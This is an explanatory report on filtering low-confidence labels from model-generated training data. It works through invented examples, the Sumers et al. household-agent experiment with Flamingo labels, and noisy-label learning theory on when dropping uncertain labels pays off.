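# Filtering low-confidence labels from model-generated training data: when dropping uncertain annotations helps and when it does not

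## What does it mean to filter a model's labels by confidence?

Confidence filtering is a way to clean training data that was labelled by a machine-learning model instead of a person. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "plane" for a photograph of a plane, "spam" for an email, or "the first answer is better" for a pair of answers. Most training needs many labelled examples, and having people label them takes time and money. A large pretrained model, which has already learned from a large amount of text or images, can label them quickly and cheaply. But some of its labels will be wrong, and a second model trained on them may learn the mistakes. To reduce this risk, the developer discards the labels with the lowest confidence and trains the second model on the rest, giving up some data in the hope that what remains is cleaner.

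### The pipeline

The *labeller* is the pretrained model that produces the labels, and the *student* is the model that trains on them. The student might be a small text classifier, a language model or an agent that acts in a simulated house. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023), the student was an agent of this last kind. The labeller was a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and it named the objects that the agent had picked up. The filtering steps are much the same for every kind of student.

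1. The developer collects unlabelled examples, say 10,000 photographs.
2. The developer writes a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question ("What is this object?"), while a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples.
3. The labeller answers the prompt for each example, and a short program turns the answer into a label. Free text needs some tidying here. Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, pull a label word out of the language model's output and map it to one of a fixed set of classes.
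4. Each label receives a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the label is more likely to be right. It can come from the probabilities inside the labeller, from agreement between repeated answers, or from elsewhere.
5. The developer sorts the labels by score and makes a cut.
6. The student trains on the labels above the cut and never sees the others.

A filter can keep either a fixed fraction of the labels or every label whose score reaches a fixed threshold. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) ranks all the labels by score and keeps the top fraction β, so β = 0.5 keeps 5,000 labels out of 10,000, however high or low the scores are. With a threshold, in the notation of *SemiScope* (Shu, Xia and He, 2026), example i stays if its confidence cᵢ is at least t. According to *Self-Training the Neurochaos Learning Algorithm* (2026),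 thresholds are more common when a model trains on its own labels.

On any one dataset, setting a confidence threshold is equivalent to keeping a fixed fraction of the most confident labels, since every threshold keeps some fraction. The two methods can differ when the developer reuses a setting on a new dataset, prompt or labeller. Even a threshold of 0.9 can remove few labels. In *AutoMalDesc* (2025), where language models labelled computer scripts as malicious or harmless, the scores clustered near 1 and that threshold kept at least 86% of the labels. Shu and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.5 removes no labels when there are two classes, because the larger of two probabilities cannot be below one half.

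### Accuracy, precision, recall and coverage

When a labeller answers in free text, its mistakes come in two kinds. A *wrong* label names a different item in the task, such as "car" for a plane. An *irrelevant* label names nothing in the task, such as "a cube" when nobody will ever ask the student for a cube. Sumers and colleagues use two measures that treat these mistakes differently:

- label accuracy = correct labels ÷ all labelled examples
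- label precision = correct labels ÷ labels that name something in the task

An irrelevant label, meaning one that names nothing in the task, lowers accuracy but does not change precision. If the labeller has to choose from a fixed list, every label is relevant, so accuracy and precision are equal.

Precision can also be computed for a single class. For "car", it is the share of examples labelled "car" that are cars. *Recall* is the share of cars that are labelled "car". If every class has the same number of examples, the average recall across classes equals the overall accuracy. *Coverage* is the share of all examples that reach the student with a label. If the labeller labels every example, coverage after the cut is β.

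Filtering by confidence lowers coverage. It cannot raise recall as long as the discarded examples still count in the denominator, because it adds no correct labels. The developer hopes the remaining labels will have higher precision or accuracy.

### Ten labels, cut in half

Suppose a task has five items (plane, car, pear, book and chair) and two photographs of each. The labels and scores below are invented.

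| Photograph shows | Label | Confidence | Verdict | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| car | car | 0.97 | correct | yes |
| plane | plane | 0.94 | correct | yes |
| book | book | 0.90 | correct | yes |
| plane | car | 0.83 | wrong | yes |
| book | a cube | 0.77 | irrelevant | yes |
| pear | pear | 0.71 | correct | no |
| car | plane | 0.62 | wrong | no |
| chair | car | 0.55 | wrong | no |
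| pear | a light bulb | 0.48 | irrelevant | no |
| chair | book | 0.37 | wrong | no |

Before the cut, four of the ten labels are correct, so accuracy is 40%. Eight of the ten name something in the task, so precision is 4/8, or 50%. Dropping the five labels with the lowest confidence leaves three correct labels, one wrong and one irrelevant. Precision rises to 3/4, or 75%, and accuracy to 60%, but the cut also removes one correct label.

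The same ten photographs and labels could instead have confidence scores that are unrelated to whether each label is correct.

| Photograph shows | Label | Confidence | Verdict | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chair | car | 0.96 | wrong | yes |
| pear | pear | 0.93 | correct | yes |
| pear | a light bulb | 0.91 | irrelevant | yes |
| car | car | 0.88 | correct | yes |
| car | plane | 0.85 | wrong | yes |
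| plane | plane | 0.79 | correct | no |
| chair | book | 0.72 | wrong | no |
| book | a cube | 0.64 | irrelevant | no |
| book | book | 0.60 | correct | no |
| plane | car | 0.52 | wrong | no |

Of the five remaining labels, two are correct, two are wrong and one is irrelevant. Precision is still 2/4 and accuracy is still 2/5, so the developer has discarded half the data without improving either, much as if the five removed labels had been picked at random. A threshold would not have helped. A cutoff of 0.9 keeps three labels in each table, all of them correct in the first table but only one correct in the second.

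### Ranking and calibration

The tables differ in how well the scores rank the labels. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Four correct and six incorrect labels form 24 pairs. The correct label has the higher score in 22 pairs in the first table, an AUC of 0.92, and in 13 pairs in the second, an AUC of 0.54.

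*Calibration* is a different property. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual rate of being right, so that nine in ten labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. The scores in the first table are badly calibrated, averaging 0.71 when only 40% of the labels are correct, yet the filter works. Keeping a fixed fraction depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave the same five labels, while a threshold of 0.9 would then keep none. Scores can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which labels to drop, as when a labeller that is right 40% of the time gives every label a score of 0.4.

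A developer who keeps the highest-scoring half of the labels needs only a score that ranks them reasonably well. If the developer instead picks a cutoff of 0.9 to have at most one error in ten, the score is being used as a probability and must also be calibrated. Papers do not always distinguish ranking from calibration. Lang and colleagues write that with a well-calibrated score the kept labels should get less accurate as β grows, but strictly speaking this checks the ranking.

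In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model called Jev labelled texts for a range of tasks and gave confidence scores that were supposed to be calibrated. On a task about empathy, 78% of the texts had a score of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those labels were right, compared with 37.1% of all labels on the task. The scores far overstated the labels' accuracy and were hardly any use for ranking them. On most other tasks, the scores still helped to rank the labels.

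An experiment in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined seven signals that take little compute, such as how far repeated answers agreed, into one score for each of 100 answers from a language model. Of these, 62 were correct, including 47 of the 50 with the highest scores. The AUC was 0.833, but the ranking failed in the lower half, where six of the next 25 answers were correct, compared with nine of the bottom 25. With so few answers, that reversal could easily be chance, but a single AUC doesn't show whether a ranking works at every cutoff. The score also came from a statistical model fitted to answers whose correctness was already known, which a developer with no checked labels could not do.

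### Where the method came from

Filtering labels by confidence is older than pretrained models and grew out of *self-training*, in which a model labels new examples for itself. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a pattern detector that learns from its own output instead of a teacher's, and showed that it never quite becomes the optimal detector but in practice does almost as well. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used a confidence threshold to teach a program the two senses of words such as "plant". Nearby clue words ("life", "manufacturing") identified the sense in 188 of 7,538 sentences. A classifier trained on those 188 then tagged the rest, the program added the tags whose probability was above the threshold to its training data, and the cycle repeated. Accuracy in tests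 was above 96%. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, explain that such methods take only some of the labels in each round because a classifier retrained on all of its own predictions would perform just like the original. They also describe a variant that keeps a set proportion of the most confident examples and raises that proportion each round, up to one half.

Deep learning researchers took up the idea in the 2010s. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) trained a neural network on its own top guess for each unlabelled image, whatever the confidence, and gave these guesses more weight as training went on. Later methods added a confidence threshold. The best known is *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), which, according to *DoubleMatch* (2022), took its confidence rule from a slightly earlier method called UDA. FixMatch shows the network a lightly altered image, keeps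 the prediction only if the top probability is at least 0.95, and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. With 250 labelled images, it reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99 did about as well as 0.95, while a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of the labels mattered more than their number. This may not hold for a pretrained labeller, because FixMatch recomputes its labels throughout training, so an image that fails the test early on can pass once the network has improved. In the six-step pipeline above, the labeller runs only once, so discarded examples get no second chance.

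### What the outcome depends on

Whether dropping low-confidence labels helps depends on three things. One is how well the confidence scores identify wrong labels, which is the only difference between the two tables. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) calls this the main limitation of selecting by confidence, because standard neural network training does not guarantee trustworthy scores.

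The value of filtering also depends on how much harm the removed errors would have done. A student trained on a photograph of a plane labelled "car" learns something false about a word it will need. If the label is "a cube", a word the student won't need, the error may do little more than waste an example. If most of a labeller's mistakes are harmless, filtering helps little even when the confidence score identifies all of them.

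Finally, the cut can also remove useful examples. Hard examples tend to get low scores, as mislabelled ones do, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that selection may leave only the "easy" cases. Rahman and Caragea similarly object that fixed thresholds often exclude varied examples that score lower. Rare classes are especially at risk. Shu and colleagues warn that in security data, where attacks are much rarer than normal activity, a model's labels can already under-represent the rare class before any filtering. In the first table, the cut raised precision from 50% to 75% but also removed the only correct label for a pear.

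## What happened when an embodied agent lost the least confident half of its labels?

Sumers and colleagues wanted to teach a simulated household agent the names of objects without paying people to describe what it did. They had a vision-language model write the descriptions instead, and between a quarter and a half of them were wrong, depending on the prompt. Dropping the least confident half of the labels raised the agent's success rate by 26 percentage points with one prompt and by less than 2 with the other. The experiment dates from 2023 and its labeller is now old, but it is a good place to start because the prompt changed while the labeller and the task stayed the same.

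### Labelling behaviour after the fact

The method builds on *hindsight relabelling*, which replaces the goal an agent was pursuing with one it reached. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so they are a good example of how to hit that spot. Their method therefore stores each episode with its original goal and again with a goal the agent reached. In the simplest version, the new goal is whatever the agent had achieved at the end of the episode.

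Hindsight relabelling can help a lot when success is rare. In one test, an agent had to turn a row of bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time, with no credit until the whole pattern matched. A standard reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards by trial and error, could solve only rows of up to 13 bits. With hindsight relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50.

In those experiments the new goals were always correct, because the simulator provided the puck's final position and a fixed function converted that state into a goal it satisfied. No simple function can convert the pixels of an image into a goal in words, such as "lift the plane". Sumers and colleagues used a vision-language model instead. The model names the object in the final image of an episode, sometimes wrongly, and they then label the episode as a demonstration of lifting that object.

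Developers still use models to relabel behaviour, usually with some check on the result. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first discards robot trajectories that contain only accidental motion, and *AgentHER* (2026) uses a second language model to verify each new task description.

### The task, the agent and the labeller

The agent operated in the Playhouse, a 3D environment of randomly arranged rooms with furniture, toys and household objects. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) describes how people and agents control a virtual robot there that can walk, grasp things and talk. The team collected 275,676 five-minute training episodes by having pairs of people play together, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. This took a lot of human labour, and teaching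 an agent new objects in the same way would take more.

The agent learned by *behavioural cloning*, which means learning to copy recorded actions. At each moment t of a recording, the agent has received the observations o up to that moment, including the instruction, and the recording contains the action a that came next. Leaving out some bookkeeping about batches, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ ln π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ)

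where π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ) is the probability that the agent, with parameters θ, gives to the recorded action. The loss is small when the agent would probably have done the same thing. There is no reward anywhere in this formula. If a recording of someone lifting a plane carries the instruction "lift a car", behavioural cloning trains the agent to respond to that instruction by lifting a plane, and nothing in the training signal marks this as a mistake.

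Sumers and colleagues started with an agent that had learned from recordings of people. For the "Lift" task, they chose ten objects and collected about 10,000 trajectories, each a recording of one episode's observations and actions. The labeller named the object in each final image, and the agent then trained on the trajectories with these names as instructions. In the test, they instructed the agent to lift one of the ten objects, and it succeeded if it lifted the right one.

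The labeller was the largest version of Flamingo, with 80 billion parameters. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (*Flamingo*, 2022) built it by connecting a vision network to an already trained language model, so that it could read images mixed with text and write the text that follows. A user can give it a new task by putting some image-and-answer pairs before the image in question. Sumers and colleagues tried a zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt with 32 examples.

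The few-shot prompt looked like the safer choice because Alayrac and colleagues had found that the largest Flamingo model scored higher with 32 examples than with none on each of 15 benchmarks. Their zero-shot prompts did contain two worked examples with the images left out. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, the score rose from 31.6 to 49.8 with the 32 examples.

### Better labels, worse agent

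Here too, the examples made the labels more accurate, raising accuracy from 54.7% for zero-shot labels to 77.2% for few-shot labels. But the agent trained on the few-shot labels did worse.

| Training labels | Label accuracy | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original agent) | – | 7.1% |
| Zero-shot | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Few-shot, 32 examples | 77.2% | 52.9% |
| Perfect labels | 100% | 97.9% |

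The original agent, in the first row, could hardly do the task, so almost everything the other agents could do came from the new training. The agent with perfect labels, in the last row, almost always succeeded, so the trajectories were good enough and the student was able to learn from them. The gap between the two middle rows and the last one therefore comes from the labels.

Oddly, the average mistake in the few-shot labels also did more than twice as much harm as the average mistake in the zero-shot labels. Of the zero-shot labels, 45.3% were incorrect, and the agent with those labels finished 33.5 points below the one with perfect labels, a loss of about 0.7 points of success for each point of label error. Only 22.8% of the few-shot labels were incorrect, but the agent with those labels finished 45 points below, a loss of about 2 points of success for each point of error.

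Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of mistakes the two prompts produced. Wrong labels from the zero-shot prompt were often irrelevant names for things outside the ten objects. The few-shot prompt steered the labeller towards the task's vocabulary, which produced many more correct names but also made a wrong label more likely to be the name of another of the ten objects.

The counts below show how 100 trajectories might have divided up. The counts of correct labels are the reported accuracies, rounded, and the other counts are invented.

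| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Irrelevant | Accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 55 | 6 | 39 | 55% | 90% |
| Few-shot | 77 | 19 | 4 | 77% | 80% |

The few-shot prompt produced 22 more correct labels and about half as many mistakes in total, but three times as many wrong labels, the kind of mistake that teaches the agent to pick up the wrong thing. Precision excludes irrelevant labels, so it ranks the two prompts in the same order as the agents' success rates, while accuracy ranks them in the opposite order.

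### Why a wrong label does more harm than an irrelevant one

Behavioural cloning makes the difference easy to work out. Suppose 100 trajectories have the label "car", all in rooms with both a car and a plane. In 80 of them the agent lifted the car and in the other 20 it lifted the plane. If the student goes for the car with probability p, its loss on that choice is

−80 ln p − 20 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.8. A student that fits this data perfectly will pick up the plane one time in five when the instruction is to lift a car. And 0.8 is exactly the precision of the label "car".

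Suppose the labeller also called another 50 car trajectories "a cube". These don't affect the calculation, because they train the agent's response to "lift a cube", an instruction nobody will give it. The agent does have 50 fewer examples of lifting a car on request, which matters if examples are scarce. But the mislabelled trajectories may also help, since they still show how to walk up to an object and grasp it.

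An irrelevant label, then, is close to no label. The zero-shot labeller was in effect abstaining on many of the images it could not match to a task object, though it was not set up to do so. This suggests caution about the common practice of making the labeller choose from a fixed list. If the 39 irrelevant zero-shot labels in the invented table had to become names from the list, and 20 came out correct and 19 wrong, accuracy would rise from 55% to 75%, but precision would fall from 90% to 75%.

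The calculation predicts a success rate roughly equal to precision, but the few-shot agent did much worse than that. Precision can never be lower than accuracy, because it divides the same number of correct labels by an equal or smaller total, so the few-shot labels had an overall precision of at least 77.2%. The agent succeeded 52.9% of the time. Part of the reason may be that overall precision hides differences between names. If the labeller seldom uses the name "plane" and is usually wrong when it does, overall precision hardly changes, but the agent will fail most tests that involve a plane. Conflicting demonstrations may also make the agent hesitate or change course halfway, which the calculation leaves out because it treats the whole episode as a single choice.

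*Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) found a similar difference between kinds of error. It trained networks to distinguish two groups of examples and added two kinds of mislabelled data. Examples from one group with the other group's label did considerably more damage than examples that belonged to neither group. The parallel is loose because the irrelevant part was the example in that study but the label in the Playhouse.

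Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*. They took good demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and gave 30% of them the instruction for a different task in the same set. In this report's terms, these labels were all wrong rather than irrelevant. They then compared each demonstration with similar ones in the data and removed those whose instructions did not fit the images and movements. On LIBERO-Goal, success rose from 58.7% to 77.5%. On LIBERO-Object, it fell from 86.2% to 83.2%, well within the variation between training runs.

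Holk and colleagues think the robot could often guess the task in LIBERO-Object from the layout of the scene, so it did not need to learn what the instructions meant. To check, they kept the scenes and changed the instructions to ask for a different object. The robot trained on unfiltered data grasped the object that the scene suggested in 40.3% of attempts and the one in the instruction in only 28.3%. For the robot trained on filtered data, the figures were 14.3% and 41.4%. The wrong labels had therefore done harm that the ordinary test could not detect. By contrast, the room in the Lift task contains several objects and gives no clue about which one to lift.

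### Dropping the least confident half

If the few-shot agent did worse because of wrong labels, removing them should help it. Sumers and colleagues sorted each set of labels by the labeller's confidence, dropped the bottom 50% and trained new agents on the rest.

| Prompt | Success, all labels | Success, most confident half | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 64.4% | 66.1% | +1.7 |
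| Few-shot | 52.9% | 78.6% | +25.7 |

Filtering took the few-shot agent from clearly worse than the zero-shot agent to clearly better. Its score had been about halfway between the original agent's score and the score with perfect labels, and filtering raised it to almost four fifths of the way. The zero-shot agent's score changed by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

About 7,720 of the 10,000 few-shot labels were correct and 2,280 were wrong, so removing 5,000 labels meant losing at least 2,720 correct ones, even if the filter had caught every mistake. That left at most 5,000 correct labels, fewer than the roughly 5,470 in the unfiltered zero-shot set. The agent trained on the filtered set still did 14 points better than the zero-shot agent, so the number of correct labels was evidently not what limited these agents' performance.

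To see why filtering affected the prompts so differently, Sumers and colleagues plotted precision against the share of labels removed, in steps of one tenth. They could measure precision because the simulator records which object the agent actually lifted. The curve stays flat if the confidence scores are unrelated to correctness. As the least confident labels were removed, precision rose for the few-shot prompt but improved little for the zero-shot prompt.

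Histograms of the confidence scores show the same pattern. Correct few-shot labels were concentrated at high confidence and incorrect ones lower down, so a cut in the middle removed a much larger share of the incorrect labels than of the correct ones. For zero-shot labels, the two groups overlapped much more, so any cut removed a similar share of both.

The flat zero-shot result has two plausible explanations, which the experiment does not separate. First, the scores may have ranked the labels badly. Without examples, the labeller can phrase an answer in many ways ("plane", "a toy plane", "an aeroplane"), so the probability of any one phrase can be low even when the labeller has recognised the object. Second, there may have been less to gain from filtering, if most of the mistakes were irrelevant labels. In the invented table, only 6 of the 100 zero-shot labels are wrong, compared with 19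 of the few-shot labels.

It would help to know what the confidence score was, but Sumers and colleagues do not give a formula. The obvious candidate is the probability that Flamingo gives to its own answer. Alayrac and colleagues write the probability of a text y, given the images x, as a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words):

p(y | x) = ∏ₗ p(yₗ | y₍<ₗ₎, x₍≤ₗ₎)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the text and images before it. Multiplying them penalises long answers. If "car" is one token with probability 0.8, it scores 0.8, while "a light bulb", with three tokens at 0.9 each, scores 0.73 and ranks lower even though each of its tokens was more probable. Averaging over the length of the answer would reverse the order, and *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a score of this kind to compare confidence with and without worked examples. The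 choice of formula probably matters more for zero-shot labels, whose lengths are likely to vary more, so it could explain part of the difference between the prompts.

Worked examples also do not always make a vision-language model's confidence more trustworthy. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested several Qwen models and found no consistent improvement in calibration from few-shot prompts. On average, the models gave their correct answers a lower probability with examples than without. The ranking may not have got worse, since the probabilities of incorrect answers may have fallen further, but the result is a reason to check the scores again for each labeller.

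### How much is a point of precision worth?

Sumers and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to predict task success from label precision and accuracy. It used 40 data points, which is consistent with ten objects under four sets of labels (two prompts, each with and without the filter). The coefficient was 1.44 for precision and 0.16 for accuracy.

With accuracy held constant, a 10-point rise in precision went with a rise of about 14 points in task success, while a 10-point rise in accuracy at constant precision went with a rise of less than 2 points. Raising accuracy without changing precision roughly means turning irrelevant labels into correct ones, so the small gain fits the idea that irrelevant labels do little harm.

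Sumers and colleagues once mistakenly write "recall" in their text where the results table has "accuracy". For a single object, the two are equal if no labels have been discarded.

Applying the coefficients to the overall results gives a rough check. The few-shot labels were 22.5 points more accurate than the zero-shot labels, which should have raised success by about 3.6 points, but the few-shot agent did 11.5 points worse. Precision could explain the whole difference if the few-shot labels were about 10 points less precise, which is believable. To explain the 25.7-point gain from the filter, precision would have to rise by 16 to 18 points. Few-shot precision started at 77.2% or higher and could rise by at most 22.8 points, so the filter would have had to remove most of the wrong labels.

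The coefficient of 1.44 is not a reliable guide to other tasks, though. Forty points is a small sample, and points that share an object or a training run are not independent. Differences in object difficulty may also inflate the coefficient. A small object is hard for the labeller to recognise and for the agent to find and grasp, so it would have low precision and low success even if the labels had no effect on the agent. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered few-shot labels is better evidence of the labels' effect, because the objects are the same and only the training data changed.

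### Was it the confidence, or just the smaller dataset?

The experiment has no control that removes a random half of the labels, so the 25.7-point gain combines the effect of cleaner labels with the unknown effect of training on less data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, by contrast, include a randomly chosen subset among their baselines.

A random cut is very unlikely to have produced the gain. It would leave precision about the same, and there is no obvious reason why an agent should learn better from 5,000 labels than from 10,000 of the same quality. The zero-shot result is also a partial control, because the cut there removed half the data too, yet precision changed little and success stayed about the same. The missing random-cut control would mainly show how much the loss of data hurt performance. If training on a random half had lowered few-shot success to, say, 48%, then the cleaner labels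 added about 30 points and the smaller dataset removed 5.

The agents were also retrained at only one cutoff, with 50% of the labels dropped. The precision curves cover cutoffs in steps of 10%, but dropping labels leaves less training data, so precision alone can't show whether dropping 20% would have worked nearly as well or dropping 80% would have worked better. All the results come from one labeller. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on photographs of toys, and the proportions of wrong and irrelevant labels among those mistakes might be different.

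For object names, a developer could reasonably have used the zero-shot prompt and skipped the filter, though the result would have been 14 points lower than with the filtered few-shot labels. But Sumers and colleagues also taught their agent categories, such as food and toys, and arbitrary preferences over objects. They used few-shot prompts for these, since the labeller can learn a made-up preference only from the prompt.

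The most important limit on this result is probably the amount of data. The agent had ten thousand trajectories for ten objects, so dropping half still left about five hundred per object, and it already knew how to walk and grasp. Discarding good labels does little harm in that case. Holk and colleagues had only 1,260 demonstrations in one of their experiments with a real robot. Removing the suspicious ones raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, but success at placing objects fell from 50% to 40%. That is a difference of only two trials out of twenty, but it is what one would expect if the robot had lost practice it needed.

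## How much cleaner must the remaining labels be to repay the loss of data?

Learning theory has had a rule for weighing the quality of labels against their quantity since the 1980s. If a labeller chooses between two classes and its errors are purely random, n labels with noise rate η are about as useful as n(1−2η)² correct ones. At a noise rate of 30%, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,600 correct ones, and dropping half of them helps only if the noise rate in the remaining half is below about 22%. Real labellers' errors are not purely random, so filtering can help much more or much less than this rule implies.

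### What a noisy label is worth

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. The official searches some travellers and notes what they look like and whether they had contraband. Every search has the same chance η, below one half, of giving the wrong answer, whoever the traveller is. The official then picks, from N possible rules, the one that conflicts with the fewest search results.

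Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of all travellers. It disagrees with a search result if the rule is wrong and the search is right, or the other way round, which happens with probability

d(1−η) + (1−d)η = η + d(1−2η)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the results. At a noise rate of 30%, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the results, and a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers disagrees with 38%. The noise has narrowed the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 8. The correct rule still disagrees less on average, but the official needs more searches to tell the two apart. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) attributes the harm from random noise to this narrower gap.

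An average over m examples typically fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so a gap 0.4 times as wide takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many examples to detect. This is where the square comes from. In full, the official has at least a 1−δ chance of choosing a rule with an error rate below ε if

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²)

In Angluin and Laird's example, an official wants to be 98% certain of finding a rule with an error rate below 20%. With 1,000 candidate rules, their formula shows that the official needs about 580 searches without noise, 3,600 at a noise rate of 30% and 14,400 at 40%.

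Later results replaced ε² with ε but kept the noise factor. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses a version in which the number of examples grows as d·log(1/δ)/ε for clean labels and as d·log(1/δ)/(ε(1−2η)²) for noisy ones, where d now measures how flexible the set of rules is. By these bounds, learning from noisy labels takes 1/(1−2η)² times as many examples as learning from clean ones.

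### The break-even rule

Keeping a fraction β of the labels leaves βn of them, with a new noise rate η′. The smaller set is worth more if

β(1−2η′)² > (1−2η)²

which is the same as η′ < ½ − (1−2η)/(2√β). For a filter that drops half the labels, this gives:

| Noise rate before the cut | Noise rate in the kept half must be below | Share of the wrong labels the cut must remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
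| 40% | 35.9% | 55% |
| 30% | 21.7% | 64% |
| 20% | 7.6% | 81% |
| 15% | 0.5% | 98% |
| under 14.6% | impossible | – |

Discarding half the labels at random would remove 50% of the wrong ones. When 40% of the labels are wrong, a confidence score only has to identify them slightly better than chance for discarding half the data to help. When 15% are wrong, the score has to be almost perfect. Below 14.6%, discarding half the data hurts even if every remaining label is correct.

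Smaller cuts can help at lower noise rates, and dropping a tenth of the labels can help whenever the noise rate is above 2.6%. For very small cuts, dropping the least confident labels helps if more than ¼ + η/2 of them are wrong, where η is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 20%, that threshold is 35%, so a group in which one in three labels is wrong would be worth keeping.

The rule compares two guarantees, so a particular student may do better or worse than it predicts. It also doesn't measure how much the difference matters. If 1,000 clean labels are enough for a task, a developer whose labels are worth 3,600 clean ones will hardly notice a drop to 3,000.

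### Errors that more data will not wash out

The most doubtful assumption is that every example is equally likely to be mislabeled. Angluin and Laird give an example of what can happen otherwise, with two kinds of input, a and b, that should both be labeled "positive". Kind a makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while kind b makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule that only b is positive disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner with unlimited data will choose it and be wrong about every a.

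The correct rule still fits the labels best as long as the error rate is below one half for every input, a condition called Massart noise. A model's labels usually break this condition. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that no random process corrupts such labels. Some inputs just get the wrong label, so the error rate for each input is either 0 or 1. A labeller that mistakes a certain toy plane for a car will normally do so every time.

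Collecting more labels eventually makes up for random errors, but when the errors are systematic, more labels of the same kind may just train a flexible student to copy the labeller more exactly. Once data is plentiful, dropping half of it does little harm, and removing the systematic errors may be the only way to improve the student. Filtering can then help even when it fails the break-even rule. The distinction between random and systematic errors also matters for preference data, where mistakes may be more common on close comparisons.

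How much label noise a learner can tolerate depends heavily on where the errors fall. If they are random, the error rate can be close to 50%. Diochnos shows that if an adversary can replace whole examples, including the inputs, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once the share of corrupted examples reaches ε/(1+ε). For a target error rate of 5%, that share is 4.8%. Errors from model labellers fall somewhere between the random and adversarial cases.

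Systematic errors are also harder to detect than random ones. Angluin and Laird show that a learner can estimate the random noise rate η without any checked labels, because the best rule's rate of disagreement with the data approaches η. A student that has learned all of its labeller's mistakes disagrees with none of the labels, so the same method would give an estimated noise rate of zero.

### More classes, and students that imitate

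With K classes, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the factor 1−2η in the formula becomes 1−ηK/(K−1). At a noise rate of 30%, ten-class labels keep 44% of their value, compared with 16% for two classes, because the errors are scattered over nine wrong classes and the right one is easier to identify. Filtering therefore helps less with ten classes, and at noise rates below about 26%, discarding half the labels cannot help, however clean the remaining half is.

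The household agent that Sumers and colleagues trained is a counterexample. Its few-shot labels covered ten objects and had a noise rate of 22.8%, yet dropping half of those labels raised its success rate by 26 points. One likely reason is that the labeller's errors were spread unevenly across objects. If it mostly confused planes with cars, those two objects formed a two-class problem with a noise rate much higher than the average. The agent also had plenty of trajectories, so losing some probably did little harm.

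The agent also learned differently from the customs official. The official picks one rule, so if 20% of the labels for some type of traveller are wrong, the rule follows the correct majority and the errors have no effect. An agent trained by behavioural cloning copies the mixture of right and wrong demonstrations, however many there are, so higher precision directly improves its behaviour.

### A kept set that is too easy

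The exchange rate also assumes that the labelled examples resemble the test examples. A confidence filter tends to keep easy examples, and whether this helps depends on how good the labeller is. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) works this out exactly for a simple two-class problem. A flat boundary separates the true classes, and the labeller uses another, tilted away from it. The labeller's errors are systematic because it mislabels the points that fall between the two boundaries. A tilt of 36 degrees gives an error rate of 20%.

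A filter with its own estimate of the boundary between classes keeps either the points far from it, which are easy, or the points close to it, which are hard. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if data is abundant, the filter is excellent and the labeller is poor, keeping the easy points gives the lowest test error, whatever fraction is kept. Confidence filtering is meant for this case. But if the labeller is excellent too, keeping the hard points is best, so a developer with a very good labeller who drops the least confident labels would discard the most useful examples.

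The theorem compares different ways of keeping the same number of examples, so it does not establish that filtering beats using them all. In simulations, Dohmatob and colleagues varied the fraction of data kept by a filter that keeps hard examples. Using all the data worked best if data was scarce or the labeller was poor, and keeping a small fraction worked best only if data was abundant and the labeller was strong. They did not run the same comparison for a filter that keeps easy examples.

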